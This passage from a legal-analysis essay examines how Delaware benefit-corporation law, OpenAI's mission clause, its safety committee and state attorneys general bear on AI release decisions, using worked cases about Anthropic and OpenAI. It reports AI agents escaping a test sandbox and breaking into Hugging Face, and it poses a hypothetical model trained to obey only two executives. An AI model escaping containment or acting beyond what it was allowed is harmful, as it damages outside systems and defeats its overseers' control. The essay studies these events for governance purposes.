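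OpenAI may also have asked shareholders to give up some of these rights by contract. In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that sophisticated investors in a private company can promise not to bring certain claims against directors, although the promise cannot cover intentional wrongdoing. Employees who received stock may have signed similar terms.

### The safe harbor and the problem of proof

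The PBC safe harbor is worded more broadly than section 367, so a judge could hold that a shareholder can sue over the mission-only duty without owning 2 percent of the shares, but that the directors can still use the safe harbor. The safe harbor could apply because a decision about releasing a model affects profit, even if the directors are not allowed to consider profit when they make it.

Even then, the safe harbor would have a limited effect, because it deems directors to have satisfied their *fiduciary duties*, and a charter can impose separate obligations. If the minutes showed that the board released a model to meet a revenue target, a judge could order the board to reconsider the release, considering only the mission, without finding that anyone had been careless or disloyal.

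If the safe harbor did not apply, directors could still invoke the business judgment rule, but it probably would not protect a director who knew about the clause and ignored it. Delaware courts can treat a knowing breach of the charter as bad faith, which exculpation does not cover. Section 365(c) protects directors only for failing to balance, so it may not help either.

The plaintiff's main difficulty is proving what the directors considered. Minutes showing that the board weighed all three interests would help most PBCs, but on a safety decision at OpenAI they would be evidence of a breach. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably keep revenue forecasts out of safety discussions, though directors who have seen the forecasts at another meeting will still remember them. A shareholder can ask for the minutes, but carefully written minutes will mention only the mission to benefit humanity.

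The clause is much more useful to a board that wants to be cautious. If OpenAI withheld a model because it was dangerous, an investor could not complain that the directors had ignored shareholders' financial interests, because the charter requires them to. The investor would have to claim that safety was a pretext or that the mission required a release, and either claim is harder to prove than a lost profit.

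### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

The OpenAI Foundation controls the Group through a class of stock called Class N. (Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated and has no votes.) While the Foundation holds this stock, it alone appoints the Group's directors. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, to sell the company or its material assets, or, with narrow exceptions, to create new stock that can vote on directors.

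According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the charter, shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes followed the ownership stakes OpenAI announced in October 2025 and the Foundation objected, a removal would have needed the votes of about 90 percent of the remaining stock, including Microsoft's. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

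The Foundation owns enough stock to bring a balancing suit, but replacing a director is faster and does not require proof of a breach.

This arrangement is weak because mostly the same people sit on both boards. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, was also a director of the Group. If the Group's board broke the mission-only duty, the Foundation's board would largely have to discipline its own members. The memorandum requires at least one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not named one, and that the two directors it had added, David Vélez and Robin Vince, served on both boards and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The memorandum also requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on the duties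 of each role, which seems a modest remedy.

The Foundation has its own financial stake, which Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion. OpenAI has also given the Foundation a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The money would go to charity, but Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant encourages the Foundation to favor speed when caution would be better for the public.

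### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee reviews how the whole enterprise develops and deploys models. It can require OpenAI to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation and the Group agreed to sign a contract that effectively lets the committee approve or reject the Group's safety decisions. Since 2024, section 122(18) of Delaware's company law has expressly allowed a company to make this kind of contract with a shareholder.

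Kolter chairs the committee. He may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors, but he cannot vote at those meetings. In May 2026, he testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. No shareholder suing over a PBC's mission has achieved as much as those two formal delays, although OpenAI has not disclosed which models they affected or how long they lasted.

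The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. It is unclear whether the committee can stop OpenAI from using a model in-house. Its authority to review "development" and require mitigation suggests that it can, but the memorandum's only example of a halt is halting a release. This matters because a company with a decisive capability might never release it. The committee also has no stated power to order a release, so it would not help a shareholder who wanted one.

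### The attorneys general

OpenAI differs from most PBCs because a charity controls it, and state attorneys general supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

The attorneys general exercise this authority through the Foundation. In a May 2025 letter co-signed by Michael Dorff, Not For Private Gain (2025) told them that they had no direct power over a PBC board that put profit before purpose, short of criminal activity. The letter seems more accurate than Latsonas's claim that attorneys general oversee both nonprofits and PBCs, because Delaware's PBC subchapter gives the attorney general no such oversight role. (Confusingly, California also calls a type of nonprofit a "public benefit corporation.") Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke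 any company's charter for abuse of its powers, but that would be an extraordinary response to one bad release.

An attorney general can, however, sue the Foundation's directors for failing to use their powers. According to Not For Private Gain, this could include failing to remove Group directors who undermine the mission, or failing, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous model. The attorney general would not need to own stock or satisfy section 367. The PBC safe harbor would not protect the Foundation's directors, because the Foundation is not a PBC.

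Under the memorandum, California's attorney general can also meet senior Group officials every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the mission, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the plan. The Group must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

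The memorandum applies only to its parties, so a shareholder almost certainly cannot sue to enforce it. Shareholders are bound by the charter, however, and can rely on its clause. In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain suggested either giving the Foundation much stronger control or writing a separate enforcement system into the charter, but the memorandum describes no such system.

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said these concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Many charities and unions disagreed. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 groups asked Bonta to reopen the agreement, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

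### The promise to stop and assist

The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company published in 2018, is separate from the legal charter it filed with Delaware. In the 2018 document, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years, with the details set in case-by-case agreements.

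If OpenAI kept this promise, it would stop racing a rival that gained a decisive capability. It might lend the rival its researchers and computing power, at an enormous cost to its own shareholders. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that competition near the end of the race would leave no time for safety precautions.

The memorandum requires the Group to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's version is a little stronger because it refers to the Group "using" those principles. A lawyer in that office called this one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain, however, concluded that the promise would have to be in the legal charter to bind the company, and it isn't there.

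A shareholder could try to invoke OpenAI's promise to help a rival through the mission-only duty. If helping a rival is a safety issue, directors must decide on the mission alone, and OpenAI has announced that it pursues the mission through the principles that include this promise. The promise is therefore useful evidence, but a judge is unlikely to enforce it as a rule. The board would have to decide whether the rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and it could easily decide that the rival was not. Latsonas has similar doubts about the same document's statement that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. He finds it hard to see how so broad a duty could bind anyone.

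The promise would be more useful as a defense. If OpenAI's board decided to help a rival for safety reasons, investors would almost certainly sue, and the directors could point out that the company made the promise publicly before any of those investors bought stock in the Group.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

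Not For Private Gain called this the biggest test yet of the duties the attorneys general negotiated, and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause. It considered the attack foreseeable and avoidable, and asked whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. It acknowledged that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

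The public facts fall well short of proving a breach of the clause. According to the memorandum, the clause binds the Group's board and the committee's members, but employees seem to have made the decisions in June and July. A shareholder could argue that the same limit applies to employees because they exercise power delegated by the board, but this is not explicit in the wording. She would also need evidence that someone continued the tests for shareholders' benefit. Carelessness, curiosity or a sincere belief that testing makes models safer could also explain what happened. An oversight claim, which depends on whether directors ignored warnings, would fit the facts better.

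Not For Private Gain's criticism of OpenAI's written rules may matter more to a future plaintiff. The company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, weaker document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European law. It applies largely to models that outsiders can use, while the older framework also covers models used internally. Only breaches of the newer framework expose OpenAI to penalties under California's AI safety statute. A shareholder trying to show that directors knowingly broke the law would therefore have fewer possible violations to cite, especially over internal testing.

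OpenAI responded by announcing new safeguards and slowing some of its training, and said the committee would oversee the investigation. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

### California's suit

California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and sent OpenAI a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general announced that a coalition of states was also demanding transparency about the hack.

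California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the Group on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and "prioritizes growth" over safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and obstructed the investigation. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

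The front of the complaint lists claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, which California could bring against any company. They do not depend on the memorandum, charity law or OpenAI's PBC status. This was probably a sensible choice, because to prove a nuisance the state has to show that OpenAI's conduct endangered the public, and it can do so without learning what any director was thinking.

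The suit could still help shareholders. A detailed complaint by a state may give them the credible basis they need to inspect board minutes, and the state's lawyers can demand internal messages that shareholders could not get under section 220. If those messages showed directors discussing revenue when they decided how to test a dangerous model, a shareholder would have much better evidence than anyone has now for a suit over the mission-only duty.

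### Musk's suit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had already tried to enforce its original mission in court. His suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman alleged that the company had abandoned its commitment to operate as a nonprofit. The suit went to trial in federal court in California in spring 2026 and failed in May because he had filed too late.

Musk lost on timing, so the case did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It also could not test the mission-only duty, because Musk sued in 2024, before the clause existed, and he did not sue as a shareholder of OpenAI Group.

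The trial did produce useful testimony, including Kolter's account of the two delays. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also testified, describing the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain considered this description of the Foundation worrying, since the Foundation's committee is supposed to approve the Group's safety decisions.

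Musk's defeat also shows the danger of waiting to sue. A mission can erode over several years through decisions that each look minor, and the deadline for challenging the early ones may pass before the erosion is obvious. Shareholders of OpenAI Group have some time left, since the clause dates only from October 2025 and Delaware normally allows three years to bring a claim.

### A form that also protects moves toward profit

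Goldblatt argues that OpenAI has inverted the purpose of the PBC form. Delaware created the form to let companies that start with a duty to shareholders pursue other goals. When a company that started with a mission adopts it, directors who once had to put the mission first may consider profit, and the safe harbor protects them when they do.

OpenAI's history fits this argument well. Before the October 2025 restructuring, its for-profit business was a limited liability company whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI capped investors' returns and had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have chosen never to sell it. The restructuring ended all of these arrangements. If OpenAI's board now decides to commercialize AGI as fast as it can, and no safety issue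 is involved, a shareholder who objects has to show that the decision was uninformed, conflicted or irrational.

One answer to Goldblatt's argument is that the old rules were not very effective. They gave the nonprofit's board full legal control in 2023, and the board still could not make its dismissal of Altman last. Another is that the attorneys general kept the mission's old priority on safety and security, where it probably matters most. The argument therefore applies fully only to decisions outside the safety and security clause, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how many there are.

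## Could a suit force or block the use of a decisive capability? Four worked cases

A shareholder might sue because a board withholds a decisive capability, because it releases one, because a government makes demands about one, or because insiders keep one for themselves. The result depends on who sues and on what claim, whether they own enough stock, how closely a judge examines the decision, what the judge can order, and whether the order comes in time. No Delaware court has decided a case like these, so the answers in the table are predictions.

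| Situation | Stake needed | How closely a judge would look | Most a plaintiff could expect | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors want a withheld capability sold | $2 million at Anthropic, 2 percent at OpenAI | Barely | An order to decide again | No |
| Shareholders want to stop a release at Anthropic | $2 million, or one share if the release breaks the law | Barely, unless the board ignored the public or the law | A pause of some weeks | Only with advance notice |
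| Shareholders want to stop a release at OpenAI | Perhaps one share, otherwise 2 percent | Somewhat more closely | A pause and a new decision | Only with advance notice |
| A government makes a demand | Same as above | Barely if the board had a choice | Nothing that conflicts with a valid federal order | Seldom |
| Insiders use the capability for themselves | One share | Very closely | An order to stop and hand over the gains | Probably not |

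### Forcing a sale

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a large amount of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Dario Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary. No incident had prompted the decision. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

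Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. An investor could call the delay and the staff moves a waste of the company's lead. But no shareholder suit over the delay, or public threat of one, had come to light by December 5.

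The obvious reason is that nobody had lost any money. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, a gain of about $100 billion at a market value of around $1.5 trillion. The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption. The price kept climbing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) put the shares at $119.68 on December 3, after a high of $123.18. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of a PBC comes when the public benefit "becomes costly", which Anthropic's shareholders have not yet faced.

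Plaintiffs other than the companies' shareholders brought the closest thing to a suit over withholding. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a claim that the leading AI companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. If a court accepted that claim, an investor with a single share could try to argue that the directors had knowingly broken the law by jointly holding back models. That argument fits the November delay poorly, since Anthropic acted alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral".

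A serious legal fight would require a decision that costs shareholders more. Suppose that in the spring of 2027 Anthropic trains a model that designs new models better than its researchers can, and the board votes to withhold it from customers for a year. The share price falls by a third. A hedge fund that holds $5 billion of the stock sues, claiming that the directors gave too little weight to shareholders' financial interests.

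The fund easily meets the ownership threshold. It then has to defeat the safe harbor, and the facts favor the directors. They own stock, so the delay costs them money too. Anthropic's listing documents also warned investors, as Sharma notes, that its safety assessments may lead it to delay models, restrict access to them or withhold them from general use.

Sharma advises boards to have the chief financial officer work out in advance what a 90-day delay would do to computing bills, customer contracts, cash and executives' pay, so that they know whether the company can afford to pause. The analysis would also help the directors in court, because it would show that they had studied the shareholders' losses before deciding to accept them.

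The fund might do no better if a buyer had offered a very high price for the model or the whole company. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's offer because it was so high, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a PBC could have taken such doubts into account. After *Drakes Landing*, a PBC's board can probably turn down the highest bidder for a decisive capability on similar grounds.

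OpenAI's investors would have an even weaker case, because the directors must "ignore investors entirely" on safety and security matters, as Fried and Reiter put it.

A plaintiff who wants a sale also has little time. She needs a full trial before a judge will order a company to act, and even in *Akorn*, which was tried quickly, the ruling came 161 days after filing. Amodei defended the six-week delay as a substantial sacrifice because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, a rival would probably be selling something similar before the judge ruled.

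A judge would almost certainly dismiss the fund's suit before hearing any evidence, unless the fund could prove that the directors had a private reason for the delay. For example, several of them might own large stakes in a competitor that gained from the delay.

Investors who wanted only money might sue under securities law instead. If Anthropic had already decided on a costly delay when it sold its shares in November and had left this out of its registration statement, buyers could have sued over a material omission. There is no evidence that Anthropic had made that decision by then. Even if it had, buyers would have had no loss to recover, because the share price was well above $83.

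### Blocking a release at Anthropic

The people most likely to sue over a dangerous release have already organized. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that one speaker was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over AI safety. Former employees who share the protesters' view and kept their stock would make good plaintiffs.

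Suppose the weekend's rumors were true and Anthropic had a model that could break widely used encryption. (Anthropic did not confirm the rumors, and EconoTimes reports that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use.) The board decides to sell access to the model. Former employees who together own $2 million of stock, all bought before the decision, sue to stop the release.

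Their balancing claim would probably fail, because a judge who applies the safe harbor does not ask whether the directors were right. The directors would answer that a rival was about to release a similar model with fewer safeguards, and that banks and hospitals needed Anthropic's version to find their weak points first. They might be wrong or rationalizing. Kreps wonders whether competition, including from Chinese open models that answer almost anything, will lead companies to rethink their safeguards.

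The company could also cite its record of safety reviews. According to Sharma's account of the filing, its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities, analyzes before each release whether the model could help cyberattackers, and a board committee helps oversee model safety. Directors who had read the team's findings would have been informed, but if they had skipped this step because a competitor was about to launch, the plaintiffs would have a real argument.

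A missing approval might help the shareholders who sue even more. Because the directors in this example rely heavily on the danger from other companies' systems, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report. Whether the trustees approved it is a question of fact that a judge could answer without weighing profit against other interests.

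Breaking the policy would not by itself be illegal. But if Anthropic had put the approval rule in the safety framework that California law requires it to follow, the owner of a single share could allege that the directors had knowingly broken the law. The safe harbor would probably not protect them.

If the plaintiffs learned of the release beforehand, either claim could support a temporary order within days and a preliminary injunction in five or six weeks. But companies often announce a model on the day they start selling it. A judge might still stop further sales then, but customers could already have used the model to break into systems, which an injunction would not undo.

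Shareholders who objected to the in-house use of a model to build its successor might have a little more time. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is long enough for a temporary restraining order but too short for a preliminary injunction, which took 34 days in the fastest case discussed earlier. Amodei has proposed that legislation require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. That would give a judge time to hear both sides properly. Either period would help shareholders only if somebody outside the company knew when it began.

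At Anthropic, the former employees would probably lose on the balancing duty. Their best chance would be to show that the board knew it did not have a required safety approval.

### The same release at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the same plaintiffs could not afford the shares needed to bring a balancing claim, but they might not need to bring one. If a judge agreed that the mission-only duty is separate from the balancing duty, any of them could sue with a single share. Minutes full of revenue forecasts would then count against OpenAI's directors, though they would not harm Anthropic's.

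OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in 2026. It classified its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain found in September that the framework did not yet include safeguards for models at this level, although OpenAI had meant to add them before a model reached it. The company worked out its precautions as it went, including isolated test environments, tighter access and extra monitoring. It had paused some of Astra's training and testing, then restarted its largest training run on August 28. It has since released the model.

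A shareholder who had sued that September could have shown that the rules were late. That would have made OpenAI look disorganized, but it would not have shown what the directors had considered. They may have believed that the improvised precautions were good enough, or that defenders needed the model quickly, and both reasons are based on the mission. Without a document linking the release date to revenue or investors, she would probably have lost.

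She would have had more powerful allies than an Anthropic shareholder would. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without going to court, and a state attorney general can sue the OpenAI Foundation's directors without owning any stock. Either could act on a letter from her and would be more likely to stop the release than her own suit.

A stock market listing could change this balance. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and calls on the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights and the Foundation's power over the board will survive. The public would be worse off if balancing suits became cheaper to bring but the committee lost its power to halt models.

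The OpenAI plaintiff has the better claim in theory, but she would still most likely fail because she has to prove the directors' motive. Internal messages showing that directors approved the release to meet a revenue target would change the result, if the court also let her sue despite her small stake.

### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label it a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers whom a foreign enemy might exploit, and it threatened Anthropic's business with every defense contractor. Within hours,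 OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

Anthropic sued the government. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a guide for investors, reports that a federal court ruled on August 27 that the label was unlawful retaliation. In late October, Axios still described the litigation as ongoing.

Investors had a plausible complaint in February, since the company was risking far more than one contract, but they had almost no way to act on it in court. Anthropic was still private, and investors had just valued it at $380 billion, so plaintiffs needed to own about $7.6 billion of stock to bring a balancing claim. The directors could have argued that unreliable weapons would kill people and that many employees would leave if the company built them. A judge would have had to order Anthropic to sign a military contract it had rejected. That order would have come only after a full trial, and the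 department's deadline was days away.

Shareholders at OpenAI might have wanted the opposite, an order to stop the company from signing. Even a late ruling would have helped them, because a company can stop supplying a model it has already begun to supply. The plaintiff would have needed either 2 percent of the stock or a ruling that the contract was a safety issue and that one share was enough. OpenAI said its agreement contained limits similar to Anthropic's, which would have made the danger harder to prove. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract, and OpenAI has not published an answer. If the committee had a right to approve the contract and never saw it, a suit would have had some chance of success.

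In both of these examples the companies were free to refuse, but a valid federal order can remove that freedom and leave the directors with no decision in which to balance interests. During the dispute, the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put government orders first. The act shields a company that complies from liability for damages. A Delaware judge also cannot order a company to disobey a valid federal order, because federal law overrides state law.

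### The June export-control order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them to return on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the source for these dates, also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

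A shareholder who sued to make Anthropic keep selling the two models would have been asking a judge to order the company to commit a federal crime, and no state judge would grant that request. Willful violations of export controls carry up to 20 years in prison.

She could instead have argued that the order itself was invalid. There is a precedent in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), where a coal company's board considered a new federal law unconstitutional but agreed to obey its code because refusing meant paying a ruinous tax. James Carter, a shareholder and the company's president, sued the company to stop it from complying, and the US Supreme Court ruled for him.

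This would be hard to repeat today. The right to challenge an order against Anthropic belongs to Anthropic, so a shareholder would first have to satisfy the demand rule, and directors who prefer to negotiate with a regulator usually have good business reasons. Export-control law also exempts most such orders from the usual court review of agency decisions. The models were unavailable for only 19 days, about half the time it takes to get a fast preliminary injunction.

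If Anthropic had defied the order, a suit to make it comply would have been comparatively easy, because the owner of a single share could have accused the directors of knowingly breaking the law. A binding order therefore strengthens the case of a shareholder who wants the company to obey and leaves a shareholder who wants it to resist with almost no case.

In a suit over a government's demand, the board's decision would probably stand if the board had been free to refuse. Otherwise, the government would probably get what it demanded. If a federal court ruled the order invalid, the decision would return to the directors, not the shareholders.

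### Conviction or corporate form

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt treats the Pentagon dispute as a test of the two companies' structures. OpenAI had the industry's most elaborate mission controls but did not visibly resist the government. Anthropic, which had a simpler structure and a leader willing to risk the company's existence, resisted. Goldblatt concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" made the difference.

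Both companies were Delaware PBCs in February, so the PBC form cannot explain why they behaved differently. OpenAI's extra controls did not produce a public refusal either. The threat of a shareholder suit also explains little, because no investor could realistically have forced or stopped either decision in court.

Still, two companies are a small sample, and their positions differed. The department wanted Anthropic to give up limits it already had, while OpenAI was negotiating new terms and said it had obtained similar limits. OpenAI may have bargained hard in private, or accepted weaker wording to win the business. Goldblatt's word "visibly" is consistent with either.

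In June, Anthropic did what the government wanted, which it had not done in February under the same chief executive and legal form. The legal force of the June demand can explain the change, but conviction cannot. This is consistent with Goldblatt's argument, since he lists government compulsion among the risks that no private company can resist. The comparison is an imperfect test, though, because a leader who worries about AI may find it easier to withdraw a model than to supply one for weapons.

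Corporate form also affects whose convictions count. Amodei could accept a large commercial loss because no investor could replace him over it, and the founder share has since made his position safer. If that share had belonged to a fund that wanted the Pentagon's business, his views would have mattered much less. Goldblatt seems right about what separated the two companies in February, but leaders can act on their convictions only if the company's structure lets them. He himself accepts that structure can make failures visible and costly.

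This is only partly reassuring, because a chief executive secure enough in his position to defy the Pentagon can also ignore the company's other shareholders, including when he is wrong or wants something for himself.

### Private use by insiders

In one hypothetical case, two senior executives of an AI company tell the board that a new model has failed its tests, then secretly run it on the company's computers. They use it to trade stocks, help friends win public office, and train a successor model that obeys only them.

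A shareholder who could prove this would have the strongest claim of the four cases. It is a claim of disloyalty, so she needs only one share, and exculpation does not cover it. The safe harbor does not apply, because the executives had a personal stake. Section 144 does not protect them either, because no informed and impartial director approved what they did. They would therefore have to prove that their conduct was fair to the company, which seems impossible.

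Using the model for political influence is a less familiar kind of disloyalty than taking money, but the executives would also have taken the company's property. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of Loft, a candy company, had bought the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and built it up with Loft's money, staff and facilities. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft. By the same reasoning, a judge could give the AI company the successor model and everything the executives had earned with it.

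Delaware judges are also willing to block founders' plans before they take effect, as the injunction against Cloudflare's plan to preserve its founders' control showed. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that the Court of Chancery has since let Cloudflare seek an immediate appeal, and has set a January hearing in a similar dispute over Meta's plan to create nonvoting shares. But shareholders could challenge those plans because the companies had disclosed them, whereas the executives in this example have disclosed nothing.

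The board might deal with the executives first. If most directors are honest and learn the truth, they can fire the executives the same day, and nobody needs a derivative suit. The suit matters when at least half the directors are involved or too close to those who are, and in that case the plaintiff can sue without first asking the board to. Honest directors may be slow to find out, since they depend on management for information. At Anthropic, the president also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so an outside director who suspected senior managers would have to raise it at a meeting that one of them normally runs.

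Outsiders are even less likely to notice. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with access to the company much like an employee's. They might see heavy computing use that no official project explains. But their job is to assess safety practices, and they would probably take a suspicion to the company or a regulator before any shareholder heard of it. California's AI safety statute protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to someone responsible inside the company, but it does not cover leaks to an investor who wants to sue.

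The delay could defeat the suit. A judge could issue a temporary order within a day or two of seeing good evidence. But if the secret lasted six months and models kept improving at the rate METR measured, they could by then manage tasks about three times as long as at the start. The executives might have trained several successors and copied them to computers outside the company. A court could order the executives to stop, but someone would still have to find the copies.

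The insiders might also refuse to obey a court order. A judge can fine or jail people for contempt and can remove disloyal directors, but someone has to enforce those orders. If the insiders had a lead over states as well as companies, the orders might have no effect.

A shareholder who learned of the scheme in its first few weeks and had documents to prove it would probably get an injunction. More likely, she would hear about it much later, win the case, and recover money and stock, while the executives kept most of the influence they had gained. An early warning from someone inside the company would change this if it came while the only copies of the model were still on the company's own computers.
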